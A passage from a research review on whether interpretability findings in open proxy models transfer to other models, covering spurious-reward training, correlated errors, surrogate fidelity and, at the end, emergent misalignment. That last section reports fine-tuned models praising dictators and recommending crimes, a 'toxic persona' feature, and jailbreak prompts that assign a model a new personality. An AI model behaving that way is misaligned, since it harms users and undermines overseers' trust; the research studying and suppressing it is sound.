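*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, January 2026) applied interpretability methods to the dispute, examining a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao's team had trained on spurious rewards. During such training, the model became more confident of the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo became less confident of the answers and also worse at predicting the full text.

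To find the layers responsible, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this reproduced. Copying the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that store much of a model's factual knowledge, worked well up to layers 18 to 20 but suddenly failed at layer 21. They infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

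They then put the base model's MLP weights back into layers 18 to 20. Accuracy fell from 98 to 86 percent on a set of supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions, and from 88 to 72 percent on a similar set from the MinervaMath benchmark. Accuracy on LiveMathBench didn't change. In a more selective test, they suppressed 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a probe classified the prompt as leaked. This removed 19 of the 128 successes the model had gained on MATH-500 and none on LiveMathBench.

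The experiments show that these layers matter more for some benchmarks than for others, but they are less convincing as a measure of how much of the gain is memory. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. The base model also scored 78 percent on the MATH-500 set, which is odd for questions it had supposedly got wrong. Of the 128 new successes, 109 survived the selective test, so this circuit accounts for a minority of them, at least to the extent that they could suppress it.

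The comparison across models is the most useful part for a researcher whose target is inaccessible. Llama and OLMo showed no such pattern. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did, since restoring layers 18 to 20 cut its accuracy on 38 questions from 39.5 to 2.6 percent. The newer Qwen3-8B gave mixed results. It could complete truncated problems, it improved under spurious rewards, and its answer probabilities rose and fell across the layers in a similar way. But copying activations did not reproduce the middle-layer effect, so on that test it resembled Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues claim "within-family evidence rather than universality", which is about right for the two Qwen2.5 models but somewhat too strong if the family includes Qwen3.

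Contamination also complicates the results from the hybrid models, which were tested on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-32B as the base. If that base had memorized problems, a steering vector could have helped it recall a solution, and the measure would have counted this as reasoning. All three reasoning models would have inherited the same memorized problems, so contamination alone is a poor explanation for the large difference between Open-Reasoner-Zero and the other two. It might still have raised or lowered all three figures. Wu and colleagues' completion tests covered 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, so they don't show that the 32-billion-parameter model was clean.

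### Two checkpoints trained on the same solutions

The latest study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found large gains in OLMo2, one of the models that had served as a counterexample. It used two checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved at different points in training. One came from the end of OLMo2's main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The other was trained on 5 billion more tokens, an increase of only about 0.13 percent, from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text.

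Each checkpoint wrote solutions to newly generated arithmetic word problems, and the team assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of solutions, 16 times each, so that the two learners received exactly the same text and rewards:

| Source of the solutions | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
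| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Mao and colleagues argue that neither main explanation is complete. The problems were synthetic, so the model can't have memorized their answers. Chen and colleagues' explanation is about how many of the model's own solutions are correct, and here that number was the same for both learners. The learners differed in a state that Mao and colleagues call reachability, which is how far further training can take a learner under given conditions.

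Gains varied widely between runs. With solutions from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 66.5 points in its best run, which accounts for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point mean. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, no more than the earlier checkpoint did. With solutions from the later checkpoint, the difference doesn't depend on a single run, since the 15 runs other than the best still gained nearly 12 points on average. In a separate experiment across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three of them.

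Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. A slightly later checkpoint, starting at 20.5 percent, reached up to 68.5 percent when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23 percent without that instruction. They report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction probably prompts the model to write in a mathematical style, which training can then make more consistent. This is close to Shao and colleagues' idea that training amplifies a habit, except that the habit needn't be code.

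The dispute is still open, and Gupta and Joshi treat it that way in their survey. More than one explanation can be true, since a model may already be very likely to write a leaked answer. All of the explanations attribute the gain to something the model had before the RL began, so the early successes were correlated through their base whichever is right. It would be an overstatement, though, to say that random rewards work only on Qwen. OLMo2's results are also a practical warning that two proxies labeled with the same base model may come from checkpoints that respond very differently to training.

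### Whether a different base buys independence

Testing Llama and OLMo showed that the Qwen result depended on a peculiarity of Qwen that the other two models did not share. However, researchers have measured how often language models from different developers make the same mistakes, and the results suggest that testing a different base is only a partial check.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Stanford's Helm and 349 on HuggingFace. The comparison used only questions that both models got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. On HuggingFace, whose questions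 mostly have more options, they did so 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance.

Chance is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options usually attract more mistakes than others. If one of three wrong options attracted 60 percent of mistakes and the others 20 percent each, two models that erred independently would choose the same wrong option 44 percent of the time. Some of the measured agreement therefore comes from the questions.

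Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement depends on what the two models have in common. On HuggingFace, estimated agreement between two otherwise average models was 39.8 percent if they shared neither a company nor an architecture. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6, for a total of about 54 percent. Chance agreement was 13 percent, so choosing a model from another company with another architecture would remove only about a third of the agreement above chance.

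Agreement also rises with accuracy. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their mistakes about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more capable models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model assigns to each option. As proxies improve, their answers may therefore become less independent, even if their developers are unrelated.

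Public information about which models are related can also be incomplete. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. By comparison, the figure was 97 percent for two Llama models, one of which Meta had built from a close relative of the other.

Work from 2026 is less uniform. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models judged other models' output, and their votes carried only about as much information as two independent votes. That would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.44 by the design-effect formula. A 2026 study of Fermi estimation, in which models make rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities, did not find that models from the same family were distinguishably more correlated than models from different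 families.

The Fermi result may be compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding about shared companies and architectures, although the two seem to conflict. Failing to distinguish two levels of correlation does not show that they are equal. Kim and colleagues could detect a difference of a few points because 349 models make more than 60,000 pairs. In their third dataset, where 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, the estimated effect of sharing a company was 0.021 with a standard error of 0.012, which was not statistically significant. The tasks also differ. Two models can choose the same wrong option because it is tempting, whereas estimates of a quantity can be wrong by any amount and may all err in the same direction because the question is misleading. If unrelated models already share most of their error on such questions, belonging to the same family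 can increase the correlation only slightly. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require testing the same models on both tasks.

### From correlated answers to correlated mechanisms

All these figures are correlations between models' answers. They show that models with different bases can share influences strong enough to affect what they write, so a researcher should not set the chance of a common cause to zero merely because one proxy is a Qwen and another a Llama. But the figures don't supply a value for $c$ in the probability calculation, because the 60 percent on Helm is a rate of agreement on wrong options, while $c$ is the chance that one cause determines an interpretability result in every proxy.

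Models can give the same answers while differing internally. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B both improved on MATH-500 under spurious rewards, but copying activations located the effect in the middle layers of only one of them. Models can also have similar internals but produce different outputs, as with the backtracking direction in the Llama pair. Kim and colleagues mention findings of similar representations across separately trained networks as a possible reason for correlated mistakes, but they did not test this link between internals and answers.

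Using the same interpretability method on several proxies can also produce the same false result in each, even if the proxies rarely give the same wrong answer to an exam question. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need many models with a known mechanism, perhaps one they had planted. They could then run the usual methods on all of them and compare how often the same false result appeared in pairs of models with a common base and in pairs without one.

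## Measured agreement between open models and closed ones

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how much models agree in their answers and in what those answers depend on. They included models they could reach only through an API. They use "surrogate" for what this report calls a proxy.

It compared eleven models, which make 55 pairs. The team ran five open models itself: Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It reached the other six through APIs and treated them as closed: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. Since Meta publishes the Llama weights, only the two GPT models and Gemini have weights that the researcher cannot inspect.

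### What an API reveals about a hidden state

A language model's final layer produces a vector $z$, the hidden state. To choose the next token, the model takes the dot product of $z$ with a vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{z\cdot u_t}}{\sum_s e^{z\cdot u_s}},\qquad \log P(t)=z\cdot u_t-C.$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of the sum. It depends on the whole vocabulary, so an outsider can't calculate it from an API that returns only the likeliest tokens (19 of them in this study). But $C$ is the same for every token. If the model has to answer a question with "true" or "false", subtracting one log-probability from the other removes it:

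$$\ell=\log P(\text{true})-\log P(\text{false})=z\cdot(u_{\text{true}}-u_{\text{false}})=z\cdot v.$$

The log-odds $\ell$ are therefore the projection of the hidden state onto a single direction $v$, multiplied by the length of $v$. If an API gives "true" a probability of 0.60 and "false" 0.15, their logarithms are about −0.51 and −1.90, so the log-odds are about 1.39. An outsider learns this one number about a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, but not $z$ or $v$, so two models can have the same log-odds and very different hidden states.

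The equation is exact for one pair of tokens. In most of their analysis, Chlenski and colleagues summed over nine variants of each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE", so the equation is only approximate there. However, they found that the combined score closely tracked the single-pair score.

If the outsider removes part of the prompt and asks again, the hidden state changes from $z$ to $z'$ and the log-odds change by

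$$\Delta\ell=(z-z')\cdot v.$$

This change is the attribution of the removed part. It measures how much the answer depended on that part, which is a causal effect of the input, but it doesn't identify the mechanism inside the model that produced the effect.

### Four kinds of fidelity

Suppose two models are asked whether it is true that photography is allowed, given this passage: "The museum has no entry charge. Visitors may take photographs. Guides ask them to switch off the flash." Both answer "true" with log-odds of 3.0 (all numbers here are invented). Removing the second sentence lowers the first model's log-odds by 2.2 and the second model's by 0.4. Removing the third sentence instead lowers them by 0.3 and 2.0. These drops are the sentences' attributions. The models agree completely on the answer, but the first relies on the explicit permission and the second on the remark about the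 flash.

Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement over many prompts with $r^2$, the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's can explain. With $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the target, prediction fidelity compares the log-odds, and attribution fidelity compares the effects of removing the same text:

$$F_{\text{pred}}=r^2(\ell_S,\ell_T),\qquad F_{\text{attr}}=r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\Delta\ell_T).$$

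Mechanistic fidelity compares an internal signal, such as attention to a sentence, across the two models, so both must be open. Cross-level fidelity is the $r^2$ between a signal inside the surrogate and the target's attributions. It needs only the surrogate to be open, so it is the closest of the four measures to the researcher's aim.

Prediction fidelity corresponds roughly to agreement in outputs, attribution fidelity to agreement in causal effects, and mechanistic fidelity to agreement in internal representations. But the causal effects here come from changing the prompt, whereas steering and ablation change the activations.

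### The results for BoolQ

The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The team removed one sentence at a time from each prompt, including the instructions and the question, which gave 27,516 removals per model.

| What the comparison covers | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Predictions, all pairs | 0.718 |
| Attributions of sentences, all pairs | 0.451 |
| Attributions of sentences, open with closed | 0.404 |
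| Attributions of sentences, open with open | 0.399 |
| Attributions of single words, all pairs | 0.168 |
| Attention to sentences, open with open | 0.904 |
| Attention in an open model with attributions in another model | 0.002 |

Predictions agreed better than attributions in all 55 pairs. The difference was greater when the team removed single words from a sample of the same prompts, with a prediction fidelity of 0.719 and an attribution fidelity of 0.168. No pair of an open and a closed model had an attribution fidelity above about 0.56, so even the best surrogate left more than 40 percent of the variation unexplained.

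An open model matched a closed one about as well as it matched another open one (0.404 and 0.399). This suggests that a researcher could estimate how well her proxies represent a closed model by testing how well they predict another open model, and expect roughly similar success with the real target. However, the result covers only attributions on one benchmark, and the closed group includes the three Llamas.

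Sharing a family made little difference. Median attribution fidelity was 0.489 for same-family pairs and 0.439 for cross-family pairs, and same-family pairs did worse on WinoGrande, a test of which noun fills a blank in a sentence. Models in the same family are also less closely related than models that share a base, since the four Qwen models differ in size and so cannot have started from the same weights.

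In another experiment, the team varied the system prompt, the general instructions that come before a question. Under the new instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two models from the same company, gave very similar answers, with a prediction fidelity of 0.84. But the new instructions shifted the two models' log-odds almost independently, with an $r^2$ of only 0.095 between the shifts.

### Why attention agrees so well

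The most striking result for interpretability research is that open models distribute their attention over the sentences almost identically, yet these patterns explain 0.2 percent of the variation in another model's attributions. If a team found matching attention patterns in three proxies, the match would be real, but the team would have learned almost nothing about which sentences push a target towards "true" or "false".

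The comparison puts attention at a slight disadvantage, because attributions can be negative but attention scores can't. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign and looked only at the size of each removal's effect, attention explained about 20 percent of the variation. Part of that came from the question, which gets a lot of attention and has a large effect in every model. Among passage sentences alone, the figure was 11 percent after they controlled for sentence length.

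Another internal signal did better on the same test. How far the surrogate's hidden state moved when a sentence was removed from the passage explained about 40 percent of the size of another model's attributions, again allowing for length. Some information inside a surrogate therefore does carry over to other models, but it shows how much a sentence matters and not which answer it favours.

High agreement can also follow nearly automatically from the structure of the prompts. The distances themselves had an $r^2$ of 0.843 between open models. Most of this agreement came from differences between parts of the prompt, because removing an instruction moves every model's hidden state a long way. When the team shuffled the distances among sentences with the same role and position in their prompts, the $r^2$ was still 0.681.

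### The noise floor and the ceiling

The team used the same kind of shuffle to measure how much attribution fidelity two models could have regardless of the text's content. It shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. This left an $r^2$ of 0.175, more than a third of the observed 0.451. Nearly all of that 0.175 came from removing the question, which lowers any model's confidence in its answer. For passage sentences alone, $r^2$ was 0.404 before the shuffle and 0.017 after it, so the agreement there depends almost entirely on content.

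There is also a ceiling, because some closed models don't reproduce their own results. If $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ are the correlations between repeated runs of each model, then

$$F_{\text{attr}}\le\rho_S\,\rho_T.$$

GPT-4o's attributions correlated at 0.953 between runs and GPT-4.1's at 0.958, which limits the correlation between the two models to 0.913, the lowest ceiling of any pair in the study. The open models' attributions were identical across runs. Correcting every pair for its ceiling raises the overall median correlation only from 0.451 to 0.455, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain the disagreement between models.

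The repeated runs also revealed a change in Gemini. Its five repeats were identical, but their attributions correlated at only 0.925 with results the team had collected about two months earlier. A researcher who validates a proxy against a commercial model may have to repeat the validation later.

A closed model may also give "true" such a high probability that "false" drops out of its 19 most likely tokens. Chlenski and colleagues left those cases out, about a quarter of the sentences for a typical pair involving GPT-4.1. When they instead filled in an extreme value, the median agreement between open and closed models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. They convincingly call the drop an artefact, since the filled-in values made up most of GPT-4.1's variation. But the 0.404 still excludes the sentences on which the closed model was most confident.

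### When agreement on predictions is only agreement on the answer

Prediction fidelity looks higher than it should because BoolQ mixes questions with different correct answers. A good model has positive log-odds when the answer is "true" and negative ones when it is "false". Two good models therefore produce two well-separated clusters of points, and the distance between the clusters gives a high correlation even if the models' confidence within each cluster is unrelated. Attributions are differences between log-odds, so most of this effect cancels. Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions to check:

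| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap shrinks for "true" and disappears for "false". When both models are also right, the gap reverses, and prediction fidelity is the higher of the two measures in only two or three of the 55 pairs.

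This weakens the study's main claim, that models which agree on an answer often disagree on why. When two models both answer a question correctly, they agree moderately well on which sentences matter, and better than they agree on how confident to be. Attribution fidelity is still low, but the gap between it and the other measure doesn't support the claim, because the two are not on a common scale.

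Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94, so the open model that best matches the target's answers probably also best matches its attributions.

### Qwen2.5-14B as an explanation of GPT-4o

An average over a benchmark can hide prompts on which a surrogate works well. To find these prompts, Chlenski and colleagues calculated support, which measures how strongly the surrogate's answer rests on any one sentence of the passage. Support is the largest attribution among the passage's sentences, where a positive value favours the surrogate's own answer. Calculating it requires no access to the target.

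When the prompts were ranked by Qwen2.5-14B's support, the sentence that mattered most for Qwen also mattered most for GPT-4o on 82 percent of prompts in the top third, compared with 47 percent of the rest. In the top third, choosing a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o on 29 percent of prompts. Choosing the sentence that shared the most content words with the question matched on 63 percent, so much of Qwen's success can be achieved without a model.

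The result held for all six API models, which matched Qwen on 76 to 86 percent of the prompts in its top third. Llama-3.1-8B worked nearly as well as Qwen as a surrogate. Pairs of API models matched each other on 78 percent of the same prompts, so on these questions a modest open model explains GPT-4o about as well as another commercial model does.

Qwen's confidence did not identify the same prompts. The match was slightly worse on the one-third of prompts where Qwen was most confident than on the others, because a model can be confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence.

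Most of the success comes from questions that Qwen answers "true", which make up over 80 percent of the top third. A passage usually states a true answer in one place, whereas a false answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, and removing sentences can't reveal that. Qwen also did little to explain a target's mistakes unless it made them too. In the cases an auditor may care about most, where a target was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched on only 40 to 49 percent of Qwen's top third, no better than on the other prompts.

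### How far the study reaches

The experiments mainly covered classification, where the answer is one of a few tokens. Removing text shows only which inputs matter, so a high agreement score would not establish that two models use the same circuit. Chlenski and colleagues excluded Claude and the GPT-5 family because neither returns log-probabilities to users.

All eleven models were instruction-tuned, and none is among the base, distilled or RL-trained reasoning models the researcher would use as proxies. Base models would be hard to include because, on 100 BoolQ prompts, the log-odds of the Qwen base models stayed close to zero at every size up to 32 billion parameters, leaving little variation to correlate.

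Attribution is also harder when the target is a reasoning model, because it writes a long solution before it answers. The researcher could estimate its answer probabilities without log-probabilities by asking the same question many times. But removing a sentence would also change the solution, so the attribution would combine the sentence's direct effect on the answer with its effect through the solution.

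Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about many of the same models. They use small open models to explain expensive ones cheaply, and report over 90 percent fidelity to the explanations they would have got from the expensive model itself. Their explanation methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, remove parts of an input in 1,000 different ways and fit a simple model that predicts the answer from the parts that remain.

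The two results are compatible because they measure fidelity differently. Liu and colleagues count how often an explanation predicts the target's answer to a changed input. On film-review sentences, explanations made from Qwen2.5-7B predicted GPT-4o's answer 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for explanations made from GPT-4o itself. An explanation can weight the words wrongly and still score well on this test if most changes leave the answer the same. Liu and colleagues also use a proxy only on inputs where its answer matches the target's, which is a sensible precaution but removes many of the hard cases.

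In a practical test, the examples that the explanations ranked least important were deleted from GPT-4o's prompts until its performance fell below 90 percent of the original. Averaged over eight tasks, about 55 percent of the examples could be deleted using the proxy's explanations, about 60 percent using GPT-4o's own, and 46 percent by choosing at random. The proxy's explanations were therefore useful, providing about two-thirds of the benefit that GPT-4o's own explanations added over chance.

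### Whether several surrogates are better than one

Chlenski and colleagues compared models only in pairs, so their results contain no direct evidence that three agreeing surrogates are more reliable than one.

The pairwise figures do allow a rough prediction. Suppose that each surrogate has an $r^2$ of 0.404 with the target and 0.399 with every other surrogate, as in the medians. The correlation between two surrogates is then $\sqrt{0.399}$, or 0.632. If the researcher puts the attributions of $n$ surrogates on a common scale and averages them, the average should explain

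$$0.404\times\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\times0.632}$$

of the variation in the target's attributions. The fraction is the design-effect formula for related observations. Two surrogates give 0.50, three give 0.54, and an unlimited number would give only 0.64. Three surrogates are thus worth about 1.3 independent ones. The limit resembles the transfer ceiling in that more proxies of the same sort can't remove it. Real pairs vary widely around the medians, and the team has released its results, so anyone could replace this prediction with a measurement.

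The comparison of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to a combined test. On prompts where both had high support, they picked the same sentence 90 percent of the time. In their separate top thirds, Qwen matched GPT-4o on 82 percent of prompts and Llama on 79 percent. If their errors were independent, those success rates would have them agreeing with each other only about two-thirds of the time. Either both are more accurate on the prompts where both had high support, or they make many of the same errors. The first is likely, because those prompts are probably clearer.

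The difference greatly affects how strong the evidence from their agreement is. If the success rates were still 82 and 79 percent on the shared prompts, the surrogates would disagree too rarely to expose most of their errors. When they agreed on a sentence, it would match GPT-4o's only 84 to 88 percent of the time, compared with about 98 percent if their errors were independent. A study of several surrogates should therefore report how often their shared choice is wrong about the target, which the agreement rate does not measure.

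### Five ways in which a mechanism can correspond

The researcher's claim concerns a mechanism, and it is less obvious what it would mean for two models to have the same one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five axes along which a mechanism might correspond. Each supports a different version of the claim about backtracking:

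| Axis | What corresponds in the two models | A claim about the target that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job that a component does | It has a direction that triggers backtracking |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth | The direction works about a third of the way through the network |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the component appears | The direction existed before reasoning training |
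| Relational | The connections with other components | The same kind of later component responds to the direction |
| Configurational | The region or shape in the space of weights or activations | The direction has the same geometry as in the proxies |

Trott tested two of these on Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. He used models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained with nine random seeds. Models of the same size had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their seed, so a mechanism that failed to correspond between them would be unlikely to correspond between models from different companies.

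He looked for 1-back heads, which are attention heads that attend from each token to the one just before it. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, its score for a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1).$$

In all four model sizes, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 percent of the variation in the strongest head's score. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply. The trajectories of models of different sizes had an average pairwise correlation of 0.95, but this is weaker evidence than the shared timing because any two curves that start low, rise and level off will be highly correlated.

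The heads' location was much less consistent. In the smallest models, they tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and models of different sizes showed only a weak shared tendency towards the middle layers. If changing the seed can move such a simple component, the layer found in a proxy is a poor guide to the layer in the target. The different depths in the distilled Llama and Qwen models had already suggested this.

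Trott measured only where the heads attend, and he notes that their function remains to be tested. This matters because the BoolQ results show that attention can be nearly identical in two models and still be almost useless for predicting what changes their answers.

He also considers the objection that function is all that matters. He accepts that functional correspondence is probably the only kind strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing, but he argues that matches on other axes make the identification more secure. That seems right for the researcher, who has to show both that a direction causes backtracking (a functional claim) and that the base model already had it (a developmental one). Agreement on depth or geometry would help, but her claim doesn't depend on it.

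### What a claim about the target requires

A user who only wants to know which sentence of a contract led GPT-4o to its answer needs attribution fidelity, which she can measure on GPT-4o itself. Using an open model mainly saves her money. Predicting the answer requires only prediction fidelity, and the easiest way to get the answer is to query GPT-4o.

High attribution fidelity would make a proxy a more reasonable choice for the claim about backtracking, but it would not establish functional agreement, because models with different mechanisms could still depend on the same sentences.

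Low attribution fidelity is more informative. Chlenski and colleagues show that if a single linear map took the surrogate's hidden states to the target's, and also matched the directions that separate the two answers, the two models' log-odds would be perfectly correlated, and so would their attributions. A low correlation therefore rules out this simple correspondence for the task, although the models could still share a mechanism in some looser form. Researchers can use such tests to discard a poor proxy before examining its internals, if the target returns the necessary probabilities.

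## Emergent misalignment in open models and inside GPT-4o

A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples may begin to behave badly in unrelated settings, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

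Emergent misalignment is a useful test of the transfer step because researchers outside OpenAI looked for its cause in open models, while OpenAI looked for it inside GPT-4o.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight domains, from health to car maintenance. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not.

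To find the cause, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10 percent or less.

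Wang and colleagues called the strongest of the ten features, number 10 in the ranking, the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions by giving it a new personality in chats. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm and had different effects. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features increased errors.

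Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned during pretraining to represent many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. One of their experiments supports this quite directly. Steering the original model with the toxic persona feature made it better at predicting the text of every wrong-advice dataset, so training on that text would tend to strengthen the feature.

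The change in this feature's activity separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. But the feature was already more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were wrong, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

The team also tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. When they used RL to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it became misaligned in many domains. One version referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. However, the SAE was for GPT-4o. The o3-mini results are less helpful to a researcher whose target is a reasoning model, because the evidence for a persona there comes only from the model's text.

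The fine-tuned GPT-4o models all share a base model, so finding a toxic persona feature in them can't show that language models in general have one. This limitation doesn't weaken a claim about GPT-4o itself.

### Convergence from a single checkpoint

The best-known open-weight evidence comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They computed a misalignment direction by subtracting a model's average activation during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Directions from models trained on different bad datasets were very similar. Nadaf reports cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing the direction at every layer of one model cut its misalignment from 17 to 0.25 percent. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90 and 78 percent.

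Nadaf objects that this convergence is across datasets and fine-tuning methods, not across base models. Soligo and colleagues made every model in the study by fine-tuning one released checkpoint, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The models therefore shared their instruction training as well as their pretraining, so they are more closely related to each other than the three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B are.

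Each fine-tune is a separate test of the claim that different kinds of bad advice push this checkpoint in the same direction, and their common origin is a useful control. Together, though, they count as roughly one proxy for claims about language models in general, or about GPT-4o, which has no known tie to Qwen.

Using cosine similarity also limits the comparison to one model family. A cosine compares two vectors entry by entry, but the entries of a Qwen activation don't correspond to those of a Llama or GPT-4o activation, and the activations may have different numbers of entries. To compare directions from different base models, researchers have to compare what the directions do or represent, or fit a map from one model's activations to the other's.

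Nadaf's study shows that the common cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct existed before the fine-tuning. He ran the model without fine-tuning on the same answer twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. He used the difference in activations to find a small set of directions, a "persona subspace", for each of four domains. The four subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

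He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations. Misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers. But when he removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so the finished model may have other ways of expressing it. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Nadaf acknowledges that he may have removed the model's ability to play a bad character at all.

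Three published fine-tunes of the checkpoint changed its activations in nearly the same direction. Their similarity was 0.90 on his measure, compared with 0.11 for matched random updates, so sharing a checkpoint isn't enough to make updates similar. The agreement depends on both the bad data and something in the checkpoint that the data acts on. This result doesn't show whether another base model contains the same thing.

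Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found more convergence of this kind in three fine-tunes of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They ranked 368 attention heads in each model by their contribution to its misalignment direction, and three heads made the top five in all three models. Random lists would share at least one head less than once in a thousand tries. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output cut misalignment from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in one model, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in another and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the third. But all three fine-tunes started with identical heads, and a head such as Qwen's head 4 of layer 21 has no counterpart that anyone could look up in GPT-4o.

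### A second base and a different kind of data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of directions both in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which has a different base model. In Olmo, the directions from models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. Soligo and colleagues' result therefore isn't specific to Qwen, at least for training data in the form of advice.

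It failed for insecure code, as the similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions in Olmo was −0.04. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its misalignment rose from 4.48 to 15.28 percent. Removing the model's own direction reduced it to 1.30 percent. Convergence therefore depends on which datasets a team compares, even within one base model. Several fine-tunes on similar advice may be redundant in their data as well as their weights.

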